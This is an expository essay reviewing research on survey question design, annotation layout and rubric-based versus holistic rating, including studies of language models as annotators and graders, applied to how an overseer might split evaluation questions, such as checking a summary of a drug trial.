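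Menon's results and the telephone results are compatible if the effect of splitting depends on whether people count individual events. Nobody can recall 80 calls over six months, so the employees had to estimate, and adding up estimates for small subcategories inflated the total. Belli and colleagues conclude that splitting clearly helps only when the period is short, people count, and the subcategories help them recall particular events. It may also help over longer periods if the events are few and distinctive. They recommend against it as a general strategy because many of the events researchers study are frequent and hard to tell apart.

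### Splitting along the pattern of events

Better subcategories might make answers more accurate. *Using Decomposition as a Questioning Strategy to Improve the Accuracy of Reporting* (Dykema and Schaeffer, 2006) compared three telephone surveys about child-support payments with court records. In one survey, interviewers asked for the total received in the year. In another, they asked for the amount of each payment, month by month.

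For the third survey, the researchers built the questions around the payment schedule. Interviewers asked whether the parent had received all the weekly or monthly payments due, how many had arrived and whether each was for the full amount. They then read out the resulting total and asked if it was correct. Parents whose payments were less regular described them in groups, such as one payment of $50 and five of $30. Menon's results would support this approach, which lets people use a rate where they know one and count where they don't.

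Over the whole sample, the third survey produced the largest share of exactly correct answers and the smallest average error. The number of payments a parent had received predicted errors in the first two surveys but not in the third. But among parents who had received any payments, the single question produced the most exact answers and the month-by-month questions the smallest average error. The third survey did better partly because parents who had received nothing reported this more accurately when interviewers asked whether they had received "even one" payment. Dykema and Schaeffer describe the differences between the surveys as tendencies that were not statistically significant. The surveys also took place years apart and without random assignment, so they are only weak evidence for splitting a question to follow the events.

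### Long and short lists in spending surveys

Surveys of household spending have much larger samples, but rarely any record of what households actually spent. In *Methods of Household Consumption Measurement through Surveys*, Beegle, De Weerdt and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned about 4,000 households in Tanzania to eight survey designs. Their benchmark was a design in which each adult kept a personal diary for two weeks and staff visited frequently to check it. It cost almost ten times as much per household as an interview. The benchmark is still a survey method rather than a record of actual spending, but the researchers had good reason to think it the most accurate of the eight.

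One group of households recalled what they had consumed in the past week from a list of 58 foods, and another from 11 broad categories covering the same foods. Total reported consumption was 21% higher with the long list and came close to the benchmark. The broad categories gave the lowest average food consumption of the eight survey designs. The higher total was apparently more accurate here, unlike in the telephone experiment.

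A third group was asked about only 17 of the 58 foods, and the researchers scaled up the answers using an earlier survey in which those foods made up 77% of food spending. The resulting estimate was only about 6% below the one from the full list. If an overseer can't ask about every part, asking precise questions about the most important parts may work better than asking broad questions about everything. But the overseer would need to know what share of the total those parts make up, and it is much harder to know what share of a summary's faults lies in its main claims than what share of a food budget goes to particular foods.

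*Decomposing Response Errors in Food Consumption Measurement* (Friedman, Beegle and colleagues, 2016) used the same data to see how the long list came so close. It separated whether a household reported eating a food at all from how much it reported. In the benchmark diaries, 67% of households had consumed tubers, compared with about 58% with the long list and between 52% and 54% with the two shorter lists. The broad categories covered the same foods as the long list but missed some consumption in every food group. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to the lack of prompts.

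That is good evidence for the memory explanation, and for splitting up factual checks such as whether something happened at all. But households that remembered a food tended to overstate how much of it they had consumed in the week, which roughly made up for the foods they had missed. The long list therefore gave nearly the right total from answers that were wrong in both directions. Friedman and colleagues warn that the errors might not offset each other as well elsewhere. An overseer who tests a decomposition only by checking its final answers could miss offsetting errors like these, and then use inaccurate leaf answers as ground truth.

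People may overstate amounts because of telescoping, in which they include things that happened before the period in question. *Telescoping error in recalled food consumption* (2022) reports an experiment in Addis Ababa that randomly assigned households to one interview or two. For households interviewed twice, the first visit marked the start of the period. Households interviewed only once reported 16% more food. Their answers were probably less accurate, even though they looked more complete.

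Gibson, Beegle and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Variation in Survey Design Reveal About the Nature of Measurement*, looked for a drift towards the average in the Tanzanian data. The other designs gave estimates that were too low for villages with high consumption according to the diaries, and too high for villages with low consumption. This resembles the drift in estimates of large and small categories. But each design covered a different set of only three households per village, so chance differences between households would produce some of this pattern even if everyone answered perfectly.

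Winter (2004), in *Response bias in survey-based measures of household consumption*, compared a single spending question with questions about 35 categories in a Dutch internet panel. The single question, which covered all spending in the previous month except durable goods, gave an average of 3,891 guilders, about 15% less than the total of 4,559 from the 35 categories. A third of the 1,117 people who got the single question answered "don't know", an option that the 116 people with the longer list didn't have. Winter interprets the gap as spending that people forgot. Without spending records, though, slight overestimates in each of the 35 categories could also explain it. A preliminary comparison with a national budget survey suggested that the longer list was more accurate.

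More detailed lists commonly produce higher totals. Beegle and colleagues cite a comparison in El Salvador in which a detailed list raised reported consumption by 31%, and a pilot in Ecuador in which it raised reported food spending by 67%. In their review *Asking Households about Expenditures*, Crossley and Winter (2015) agree that more categories produce higher totals, but they are not certain that those totals are always more accurate. They also question treating diaries as the gold standard, since people tire of keeping them. In the American Consumer Expenditure Survey of 1987, recorded spending fell by 11% from the first week to the second. The researchers in Tanzania found no such decline in their closely supervised diaries, which makes their benchmark more credible than most.

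A long list can also lower the reported total. Interviewers often ask whether a household bought an item and, if so, how much it spent. Crossley and Winter describe experiments by Kreuter and colleagues in which people learned that saying "no" let them skip the second question, and said it more often as the interview went on. A reviewer who must explain every fault, but can move on after marking "no fault", has the same incentive. The reviewer would be most likely to leave out faults near the end of a long rubric, which would make a bad response look good.

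### Events that a broad question misses

People may remember an event but not report it because they don't think the question covers it. This is a particular problem in surveys of sexual violence, where a broad question may use a word such as "rape" that some victims would not apply to what happened to them. A behaviourally specific question describes the act instead.

*Measuring Rape Against Women* compares two national surveys of American college women whose designs were alike in some ways and deliberately different in others. *Effects of Survey Question Wording on Rape Estimates* (2009) examines the same surveys and concludes that behaviourally specific questions may produce larger estimates. The comparison was quasi-experimental and had no record of the true number, so the difference between the estimates can't show how accurate either one was. The case for the specific questions is that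 someone who says a described act happened has reported that act, whatever they would call it.

These are checks of fact, and splitting the question improves both the answers and the definition of the category. With a broad question, each respondent decides what belongs in the category, whereas with specific questions the survey designers decide in advance. They can decide badly, if a description covers acts outside the intended category or leaves out some that belong.

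### When the text is in view

Nearly everyone in these studies answered from memory, and in the telephone experiment an assistant was there to make sure that nobody consulted records. A reviewer of the drug trial can look at the report. If a table lists withdrawals by date, forgetting and telescoping are no longer a concern. Counting is also much easier with the cases on the page, and splitting did best when people counted. The telephone results are therefore probably too pessimistic about splitting for checks of fact with a short text at hand.

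Specific questions also help reviewers who rely less on memory because the text is in front of them. A reviewer asked whether a report mentions any serious harm may overlook a sentence about a patient who fainted and spent a night in hospital. Asking about hospital admissions would catch that case, because it makes clear that the overnight stay counts.

But people who have access to a text don't necessarily count what is in it. A reviewer with an hour and 300 pages will skim, and may then answer from an overall impression. The students in the committee experiment had read all 27 opinions only minutes earlier, and splitting the minority still raised their count by more than a third. Unlike the reviewer, though, the students could not look back at the text, and they had seen the opponents in separate groups while reading, not just when answering. Fiedler and Armbruster varied only the questions,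 but their participants could not look back either. It is therefore unclear how much of the category-split effect remains when people can check the text as they answer.

An overseer can at least look for signs that reviewers are estimating. In Winter's survey, 47% of the answers to the single question were multiples of 1,000 guilders, which suggests that people were estimating. A reviewer who reports "about 20" headaches in a long appendix has probably done the same. If the overseer asks for the page number of each one, the reviewer has to count them.

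## Wording, order and format of a single question

Asking reviewers for page numbers changes how they work without changing what the question is about. Much smaller changes can also alter people's answers, even to a leaf that is as narrow as it can be. An overseer might reword the leaf, move it or put it on another screen.

### Framing and ambiguity

A framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions lead people to give different answers. Two questions are equivalent if the right answer to one always determines the right answer to the other. "Did more than 20 patients withdraw?" and "Did 20 patients or fewer withdraw?" are equivalent because their right answers are always opposite.

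Ambiguity is a different problem. When asked "Did many patients drop out?", one reviewer may count patients who died, while another counts only those who chose to leave. If two wordings mean different things to readers, the answers should differ, and both sets may be right.

Researchers test whether wording changes answers with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different wordings of a question. Let *p*₁ be the share of people who answer yes to the first wording, *p*₂ the share whose answer to the second implies yes, and *t* the share who would say yes if everyone answered correctly. The errors are *p*₁ − *t* and *p*₂ − *t*, which differ by *p*₁ − *p*₂ whatever *t* is. If two equivalent wordings give answers 20 points apart, an overseer can therefore tell that at least one of them is off by 10 points or more, even without knowing the correct answers.

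The same reasoning fails for ambiguous wordings, because each has its own *t*. A framing effect violates the answering premise, whereas ambiguity undermines the division premise, since reviewers may be answering a leaf question that nobody meant to ask.

### Gains, losses and bans

The best-known framing effect comes from a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. People chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same choice in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

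The 50-point difference is a framing effect only if the two versions are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that they may not be, because people can read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved." Some of the difference may therefore come from ambiguous wording rather than framing.

In the drug trial, 15% of patients left the drug group, so 85% stayed. A reviewer with the table can report either number correctly. But whether it was misleading to omit this information is a judgment, and the reviewer's answer could well depend on whether the question mentions the 15% who left or the 85% who stayed.

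Fewer people may say that something should be forbidden than that it should not be allowed, although the two also seem equivalent. In 1941, Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a comparable sample said it should forbid them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) give a similar pair of questions about cigarette advertisements on television as an example of how a small change in wording affects survey answers. A common explanation is that people without a firm view say no to both questions, since forbidding and allowing both sound like taking action.

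### Agreeing with the question

People tend to answer "agree", "yes" or "true" more often than "disagree", "no" or "false", whatever the question, which is called agreement bias or acquiescence. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Hill and Roberts measured this bias by randomly giving people either a claim or its opposite. They asked 53 such questions in six surveys in the United States and China. On all but one, more people endorsed the claim by agreeing with it than by disagreeing with its opposite.

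One true claim was that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election. The share of respondents who endorsed it was 64% when they had to agree with the claim and 22% when they had to reject its opposite. If the whole gap came from people who agree with any statement, they would make up 42% of the sample.

Agreement bias clearly affects questions of fact as well as opinions. It can be mistaken for knowledge, because people who agree with everything do well on true statements and badly on false ones. In a rubric, the bias would tend to make responses pass too easily if every criterion describes a merit, such as "the summary reports the withdrawals", and fail too easily if every criterion describes a fault. The effect is probably weaker when reviewers can check the text, because the bias comes partly from people agreeing when they don't know the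 answer.

A question can avoid the problem by naming the quality that people are to rate. "How misleading is the omission?" gives reviewers no statement to agree with, unlike "Do you agree that the omission is misleading?" (It may still hint that the omission is misleading to some degree.)

The size of agreement bias also depends on who answers. Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected their original analysis because it had treated the code −3105 as the education level of 14 people whose education was unknown. Without those 14, the most educated respondents appeared to have the strongest bias, contradicting decades of research. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traced this result to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. In the paper's 2025 repeat of the experiment, the bias averaged about 12 percentage points on the original survey platform but 5 on a better panel, where education made no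 difference. Attention checks did not fully solve the problem, so an overseer who recruits reviewers online can't rely on them alone.

### Two questions in one

A double-barrelled question asks two things but accepts only one answer. If the leaf is "Is the summary accurate and complete?", a reviewer who finds the summary accurate but incomplete has to decide which part matters. One reviewer says no because the summary is incomplete, while another says yes because everything in it is true. A larger panel doesn't help, because the overseer still can't tell which question the majority answered. Splitting is clearly right here because accuracy and completeness are separate leaves. The recombination rule is that both must be true.

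Double-barrelled items can also spoil tests of wording. One claim in Hill and Roberts's surveys was that Barack Obama was not born in the United States and has no authentic birth certificate. The reversed version said that he was born there and does have one. These are not exact opposites, because someone who believes he was born there but doubts the certificate should reject both. In China, endorsement differed by 43 points between the two versions. The flaw can't explain this gap, because people who rejected both would have made it smaller, but it does make the gap an inexact measure of agreement bias.

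### Lists and follow-up questions

An overseer with a list of possible faults can ask reviewers to tick all that apply or to answer yes or no for each. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) tested both formats on students at Washington State University. The students marked 4.1 options on average when they ticked boxes and 5.0 when they had to answer every item. They marked more options in the forced-choice format in all 16 comparisons, though one difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the web surveys, the forced-choice format also took about two and a half times as long.

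The forced format affected reports of both facts and opinions, but it affected opinions more. On factual lists, such as the food vendors that students had used, it added about half an option on average. On opinion lists, such as the descriptions that fitted the campus, it added about 1.3, although the opinion lists were slightly longer.

Smyth and colleagues think that tick-all lists let people stop after marking a few plausible items. Their best evidence is that students who finished quickly favoured the first three options over the last three on eight of ten questions. Slower students also ticked more boxes (5.6 against 3.7), but this is weak evidence, because ticking more boxes takes longer. Agreement bias doesn't seem to explain the extra yeses on the forced questions, because when the researchers added "don't know" or "neutral" to two of them, the new option drew no answers away from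 "yes".

The researchers had no records to show which format was more accurate. But a forced "no" is easier to interpret than an empty box, which may mean that the fault is absent, the reviewer was undecided, or the reviewer never read that far.

The forced format loses some of its advantage if answering yes leads to more work than answering no, as it did in the spending surveys. Interviewers can ask a filter question, such as "Have you ever held a part-time job?", and follow up straight after each yes, or they can ask all the filter questions first, before people learn that a yes leads to more questions.

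*Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) describes a 2011 German telephone survey with 18 filter questions about clothing purchases, jobs and income, and four follow-ups for each yes. The survey tried two orders, one with all the filters first and one with the follow-ups right after each yes. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) compared the answers with administrative records and found that people answered more accurately when all the filters came first. Earlier studies had found more yeses with this order, which could have been agreement bias. The records mostly supported a different explanation, that people say no to save time when the follow-ups come right after each yes.

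This evidence is unusually good for research on question format, because the records show which version was closer to the truth. But people don't always change their answers to avoid follow-up questions. Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* describes a study of more than 10,000 people who took part in four rounds of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. Although they had plenty of opportunity to learn which answers led to more questions, the quality of their answers did not decline.

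In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) asked people to review labels presented as AI-generated. Reviewers were less likely to correct a label if they had to supply the right value for each error they flagged.

Filters can also create ambiguity. According to Olson, Watanabe and Smyth (2018), a filter question on a sensitive topic may change how severe people think a behaviour must be to count. If the first leaf question is whether any patient suffered a serious harm, reviewers may leave out milder harms when they answer the next one.

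### Facts and opinions

Kern and colleagues cite earlier research that found questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts. Gain and loss framing and the choice between "forbid" and "allow" fit this pattern, since those experiments asked what should happen. Filters mainly affect reports of fact, while agreement bias and list format affect both kinds of question. For an overseer, evaluative leaves are therefore the most sensitive to wording, but factual checks can also be affected, even when they have a definite answer.

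Questions of fact also invite guessing. Suppose 40% of reviewers know whether the report mentions a death and the rest guess. With two options, about 70% will answer correctly, and with four equally tempting options, 55%. *Measurement Gap* cites an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% of the surveys offered "don't know" or "not sure", and about half the questions had only two options. Both choices make people look better informed than they are. (When people divide probability among the options, the number of options has the separate effect of pulling their answers towards equal shares.)

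### Five layouts for the same tweets

Labelling data for AI systems to learn from is much like answering a survey. In 2022, Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Kern and colleagues report that annotators who saw both questions on one screen found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. On separate screens, the respective figures were 46.6% and 35.4% when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when the offensive language question came first. Asking about hate speech first therefore raised its share by about seven percentage points, but asking about offensive language first did not raise the share of tweets labelled offensive.

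Beck reports that annotators rated a tweet as less hateful if they had just seen a more hateful one. They also became slightly less likely to flag tweets as the task went on.

Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in late 2022. They randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to five layouts for the same 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and each tweet got three annotations per layout.

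| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

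The single screen was a tick-all list and gave the lowest share for both labels, much as Smyth and colleagues would have predicted. But in the 2022 experiment, the single screen gave the highest share of offensive language. Because the effect of layout changed direction between the two studies, an overseer can't measure it in one project and subtract it in the next.

Some of the smaller differences are doubtful. Kern and colleagues report a statistically significant gap in hate speech labels between the two-screen layouts, 29.6% against 28.2%. But that gap is only about two standard errors even if every annotation is treated as independent, and fewer than 200 annotators produced each figure.

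None of the tweets had a verified true label, so the experiment measured sensitivity to the layout, not error. If each tweet has one correct label, the 6.7-point range for hate speech means that at least one layout is off by more than three points, but the data don't show which. Kern and colleagues also consider that all the layouts may be equally valid. In that case, changing the layout changes what "hate speech" means in the dataset.

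The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on labels from each layout and tested it on labels from all five. Accuracy, averaged over tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models did no better on labels from the layout they had trained on. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because researchers increasingly have large language models do the labelling.

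### Language models as annotators

Those newer models are also sensitive to layout. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, including GPT-5.4 and several Llama and Mistral models. Their 12 task designs varied whether a model gave both labels together, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. They ran each model on each design three times.

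Repeated runs of the same model and design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The median was lower, at 0.76, between different designs for the same model. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. An overseer who checks an AI judge by asking it the same question again would not detect this variation, because the repeated answers would mostly agree.

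For offensive language, random sampling alone gives a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points either way. When Reiter and colleagues added the variation between runs, designs and models, the margin grew to 12.8 points. Labelling more tweets would not reveal this added variation. Asking for confidence, which was meant to measure uncertainty, also raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

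The models were more sensitive to design than people were. Without the designs that asked for confidence, the standard deviation of the models' share was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 across the five human layouts. The comparison is rough because the models and the people got different sets of designs.

The effects went in opposite directions for people and models, which is a bigger problem for anyone who replaces human reviewers with AI judges. Putting both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by about 6 percentage points. It raised the models' share by about 3 points, at least when offensive language came first. A wording that works well with people therefore needs a separate test on the model that will do the labeling.

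### Separating the sources of error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate the sources of error in human labels. In their model, an annotator's tendency to give an item its correct label is the sum

*μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*

Here *μ* stands for the item's true label, *β* for the item's difficulty, *ρ* for the annotator's lasting habits and expertise, and *σ* for momentary slips, such as those caused by tiredness.

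These errors respond differently to averaging. The earlier formula for a panel's average had one term for shared error, *b*², and one for individual error. If *n* reviewers each estimate a quantity *m* times, the individual term splits into lasting habits, of typical size *r*, and slips, of typical size *s*:

*b*² + *r*²/*n* + *s*²/(*n* × *m*)

In the example of the word "mild", suppose the 20 points of individual error combine 16 from habits and 12 from slips (16² + 12² = 20²). If the slips are independent, asking the same reviewer ten times reduces the typical miss from 25 points to about 22, while asking ten reviewers once each reduces it to about 16.

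Chew and colleagues' model has no separate term for wording or layout. If every reviewer sees the same version of a question, the version's average effect becomes part of *b*, and an overseer can detect that effect only by varying the version.

Chew and colleagues applied their model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the labels and the reasons given for them. By the model's estimates, a typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 6% of clear items and 35% of ambiguous ones. The paper describes ambiguous items as roughly nine times more likely to be mislabelled, but that is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the probabilities is about six. Sentence length and the overlap in words between the two sentences made almost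 no difference.

The result is partly circular because the researchers used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous. They also tried counting a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. By that definition, the odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items than for clear ones. Many of the disagreements were evidently between readings that people still held two months later. When a panel splits over a leaf, the overseer should therefore check whether the reviewers understood the same question before adding more reviewers.

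## Rating by separate criteria or as a whole

Reviewers are especially likely to interpret a question differently from one another when it asks for one verdict on something large. If they are asked how good a summary is, one may think mainly of accuracy and another of clarity. A rubric is meant to prevent this by listing the criteria in advance.

In a holistic judgment, the reviewer gives one answer or rating for the whole object. In a criterion judgment, the reviewer gives a separate answer or rating for each listed feature, and a rule usually combines them. The education researcher Royce Sadler distinguishes the two partly by order, since criteria are set before anyone judges, whereas a holistic judge reaches a verdict first and explains it afterwards. The criterion judgments compared here are mostly evaluative, although many rubrics also contain checks of fact.

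Splitting a rating into separate criteria can make reviewers agree more, work faster, or reach verdicts closer to an outside standard, such as a test that a program either passes or fails. These gains are easy to confuse, but only the last, greater accuracy, directly supports the answering premise. Most studies measure agreement or speed, but reviewers can agree more because they all make the same mistake, and they can work faster because they no longer do the difficult part.

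### Talks, colleges and job applicants

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals criterion by criterion, because nobody had compared that method with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, therefore compared the two at scientific conventions. Participants gave each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Reliability between raters was higher with the separate criteria in four of six sessions, significantly so in three, and also across all the sessions together. In a second study, on posters, it was again higher with the separate criteria, but not significantly.

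Part of this gain may come just from adding up several ratings. Someone who gives five ratings makes separate errors that partly cancel in the total, so the total would be more reliable than a single rating even if each of the five was made with no more skill. Nobody knows which talks were best, so the experiment can't show whether the more reliable ratings were also more accurate.

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments in which participants evaluated colleges on four features, both as a whole and feature by feature. The researchers combined the separate ratings by formula, with either equal weights or weights that each participant had chosen. The combined ratings followed the four features more closely than the holistic ratings did. The method almost guarantees this result, because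 a weighted sum of four ratings can hardly reflect anything else. A holistic rating may follow the features less closely because it contains more noise or because it reflects something relevant that the list left out.

Participants also compared the colleges two at a time, which gave the researchers a fairer test. The formula matched these choices better than holistic ratings did when participants evaluated 10 colleges, but not when they evaluated 60.

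A third experiment, on job applicants, tested whether people like holistic ratings because they make it easier to let appealing but illegitimate considerations affect the result. Separate ratings did generally distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant features, but participants in all three experiments still preferred to rate holistically.

The relevant evidence on accuracy comes from predictions that can be checked later, such as how well applicants will do in a job. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein conclude in their book *Noise* (2021) that people who weigh separate attributes in their heads are no more accurate than simple rules, and sometimes less. That is a good reason to combine the attributes with a formula, but it doesn't show that the list of attributes is complete, because the person and the formula both use the same list.

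### Faster labels and better repairs

Studies with annotators have found larger effects. In *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering*, Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos (2021) asked two volunteers to judge 50 cases, each under a different government policy. In one task, the volunteers read the policy and decided whether the case complied with it, with "not enough information" as a third option. In the other, they answered narrower questions that the researchers had drawn from the policy, and a logical formula turned their answers into a label.

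Agreement (kappa) was 0.38 for the overall label, 0.49 for the separate questions and 0.70 for the computed label. The split version was also faster, at 27 seconds per case compared with 39, even though the volunteers answered more questions. Splitting a policy took 113 seconds on average and saved 12 seconds per label, so it saves time overall after about ten labels.

The volunteers agreed more on the computed label than on the answers used to compute it, because many of those answers did not affect the label. If a policy sets three conditions and a case clearly fails one, the volunteers can disagree about the other two and still produce the same label.

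With the formula, the volunteers also no longer had to work out how the clauses of a policy fit together, which they had found difficult, because the researchers had done this once for everybody. If the researchers misread a policy, both volunteers would reach the same wrong label, and the mistake would not lower their agreement. A third researcher checked a sample of 50 formulas and disagreed with four. Some of the rise from 0.38 to 0.70 therefore probably comes from replacing two people's readings of the policy with one shared reading, which may be wrong.

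In computer programming, test cases provide an outside standard for whether a program works. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 programmers to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. The programmers received either the original program or a version that a language model had split into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask.

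On 30 test problems, splitting the task into parts raised the share of repaired programs that passed every test (strict accuracy) from 30.0% to 63.3% for non-experts and from 56.7% to 90% for experts. Non-experts also reached the same quality in 12 minutes instead of 40. Splitting helped little on problems that non-experts could solve in under 25 minutes.

These are large gains in accuracy, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the result. But Wen and colleagues split the program rather than the question, so nobody answered leaf questions and no rule combined the answers. Each programmer still had to understand the whole program well enough to fix it. The experiment therefore supports splitting as preparation for judging the whole, but it doesn't show whether separate verdicts could replace that judgment.

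How the program was split also mattered. Mechanically putting every loop and if-statement into its own function helped less than the language model's split. People who guessed which of two splits would be more helpful were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, so an overseer shouldn't trust a rubric just because it looks helpful.

Dividing a text into labelled parts can help people answer questions faster without clearly improving their accuracy. In *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), six PhD-level participants skimmed abstracts of scientific papers and answered two multiple-choice questions. They took an average of 48 seconds when markers divided the abstract into background, method, result and conclusion, and 55 seconds when it was plain text. Their accuracy was 82% with the markers and 79% without, which was not a significant difference.

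The same researchers also compared ratings of AI-written abstracts by section with direct overall ratings. The ratings by section varied less, with an interquartile range of 0.26 compared with 0.40. Both methods ranked the AI systems in the same order, so the extra work of rating by section would not have helped someone who only wanted to choose the best system.

### Criteria that are harder to agree on

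Raters sometimes agree less on a narrow criterion than on an overall score. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* analyses 631 student answers to eight tasks, most of them scored by two to five trained raters. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa), was between 0.57 and 0.75 for the overall scores but much lower for many single criteria. Alpha was only 0.04 for a yes-or-no criterion on whether an answer about saving energy reached a clear conclusion.

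The paper takes this as a sign that raters agree more on a holistic assessment, but no rater gave one. The overall score is an average of the criteria, and an average can hide disagreement. If two reviewers each fail a summary on three of ten criteria, with no overlap, they agree on only four criteria but both give the summary 70%. Agreement on the overall score is therefore weak evidence that the separate verdicts are reliable, which matters if developers train a system on those verdicts.

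Raters agreed more on 28 of the 95 criteria than on the overall score for the same task. Of those 28, 25 were in medicine, where many criteria concern whether the student named a particular diagnosis, symptom or treatment. In economics, the only criterion that ever drew more agreement than the overall score was whether the student had made a serious attempt.

A low agreement coefficient can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. On one economics task, the raters agreed unanimously for 93% of students on whether the student had made a serious attempt, but alpha was only 0.15, because the few disagreements involved the rare cases in which someone had answered no.

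In research on speeches, raters gave a holistic score as well as scores for separate criteria. According to AAC&U's *VALUE Research Hub*, a site run by an American association of colleges, reliability between raters was 0.63 for the holistic score. It was higher for vocal expression (0.75) and visual aids (0.65), but lower for persuasion (0.41) and word choice (0.23). Raters can hear a speaker's voice and see the slides, but they have to infer whether the speech would persuade anyone. Asking whether a speech is persuasive and well worded, instead of whether it is good, replaces one difficult judgment with two that are no easier.

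Splitting has had mixed results with AI graders too. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared existing human ratings with those of two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. It measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows the versions in which the models saw three scored examples and received each criterion in a separate request. For essays, the criteria figures are averages over four or five criteria.

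| Task | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, criteria | Llama, overall | Llama, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essay | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Essay about a source text | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Second essay about a source text | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Whether an AI response follows instructions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The models' ratings agreed with human ratings more on the overall score than on the separate criteria in seven of the eight comparisons, though often only slightly. This is a rough comparison because it compares agreement on one broad question with agreement on several narrow ones. For the essays, the overall human ratings also came from different people than the human ratings on separate criteria.

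How the model received the criteria made a bigger difference. When GPT-4o answered all the yes-or-no questions about a response in one request, without examples, it leaned heavily towards yes and its agreement with people was only 0.17. Putting each question in a separate request raised the figure to 0.46. Llama improved almost as much, from 0.17 to 0.45. (Layout affects human annotators as well, though not always in the same direction.)

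Huynh and colleagues also blame the combining rule for the poor results on following instructions. The rule scored a response by the share of questions answered yes, which gives every question the same weight. This is a conjecture, because they didn't try another rule on the same answers, but the human ratings lend it some support. The same experts rated each response as a whole and answered the separate questions about it, and the two sets of scores agreed only moderately, with a tau between 0.5 and 0.6. Noise must explain some of the gap. The experts could also have given the questions unequal weight or cared about something the questions didn't cover.

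### A misleading summary made of true sentences

A rubric can include a criterion about the whole text, but many fact-checking systems check only small pieces. In decompose-then-verify, a language model splits each sentence into subclaims, looks up evidence for them and marks each subclaim as supported or not. Under a common rule, a sentence counts as supported only if all its subclaims are.

Taking a claim out of context can make it impossible to judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues give the example of a subclaim about patients' mean vitamin D level, whose truth depends on which patients it refers to. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, require each subclaim to make sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns. Their system also identifies relations such as cause, comparison and negation before splitting a sentence,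 so that it can preserve them.

They also found that the number of subclaims may matter. A method that produced about 23 subclaims on average and one that produced fewer than two both scored about 66% on macro-F1, which measures accuracy with equal weight on supported and unsupported claims. Their own method produced about eight and scored 72%. The methods also used different models and training, so the number of subclaims can't be the whole explanation.

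Rewriting a subclaim can restore a name or a date from the surrounding text. It can't restore a fact that the text never mentioned. Suppose the summary of the drug trial contains these three sentences:

- Of the patients who took the drug, 85% completed the trial.
- Among patients who completed the trial, side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo.
- Most side effects were mild.

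All three sentences are true, but 85% is a poor result, because 94% of the placebo group completed the trial. The second sentence is worse, because it compares only the patients who stayed. If 51 of the 170 who stayed on the drug had side effects, as did 56 of the 188 who stayed on the placebo, the rate is 30% in both groups. If 24 of the 30 who left the drug group and 4 of the 12 who left the placebo group also had side effects, the rates among everyone who entered the trial are 37.5% and 30%. The difference doesn't appear in the summary because many of the patients with side effects had left the drug group.

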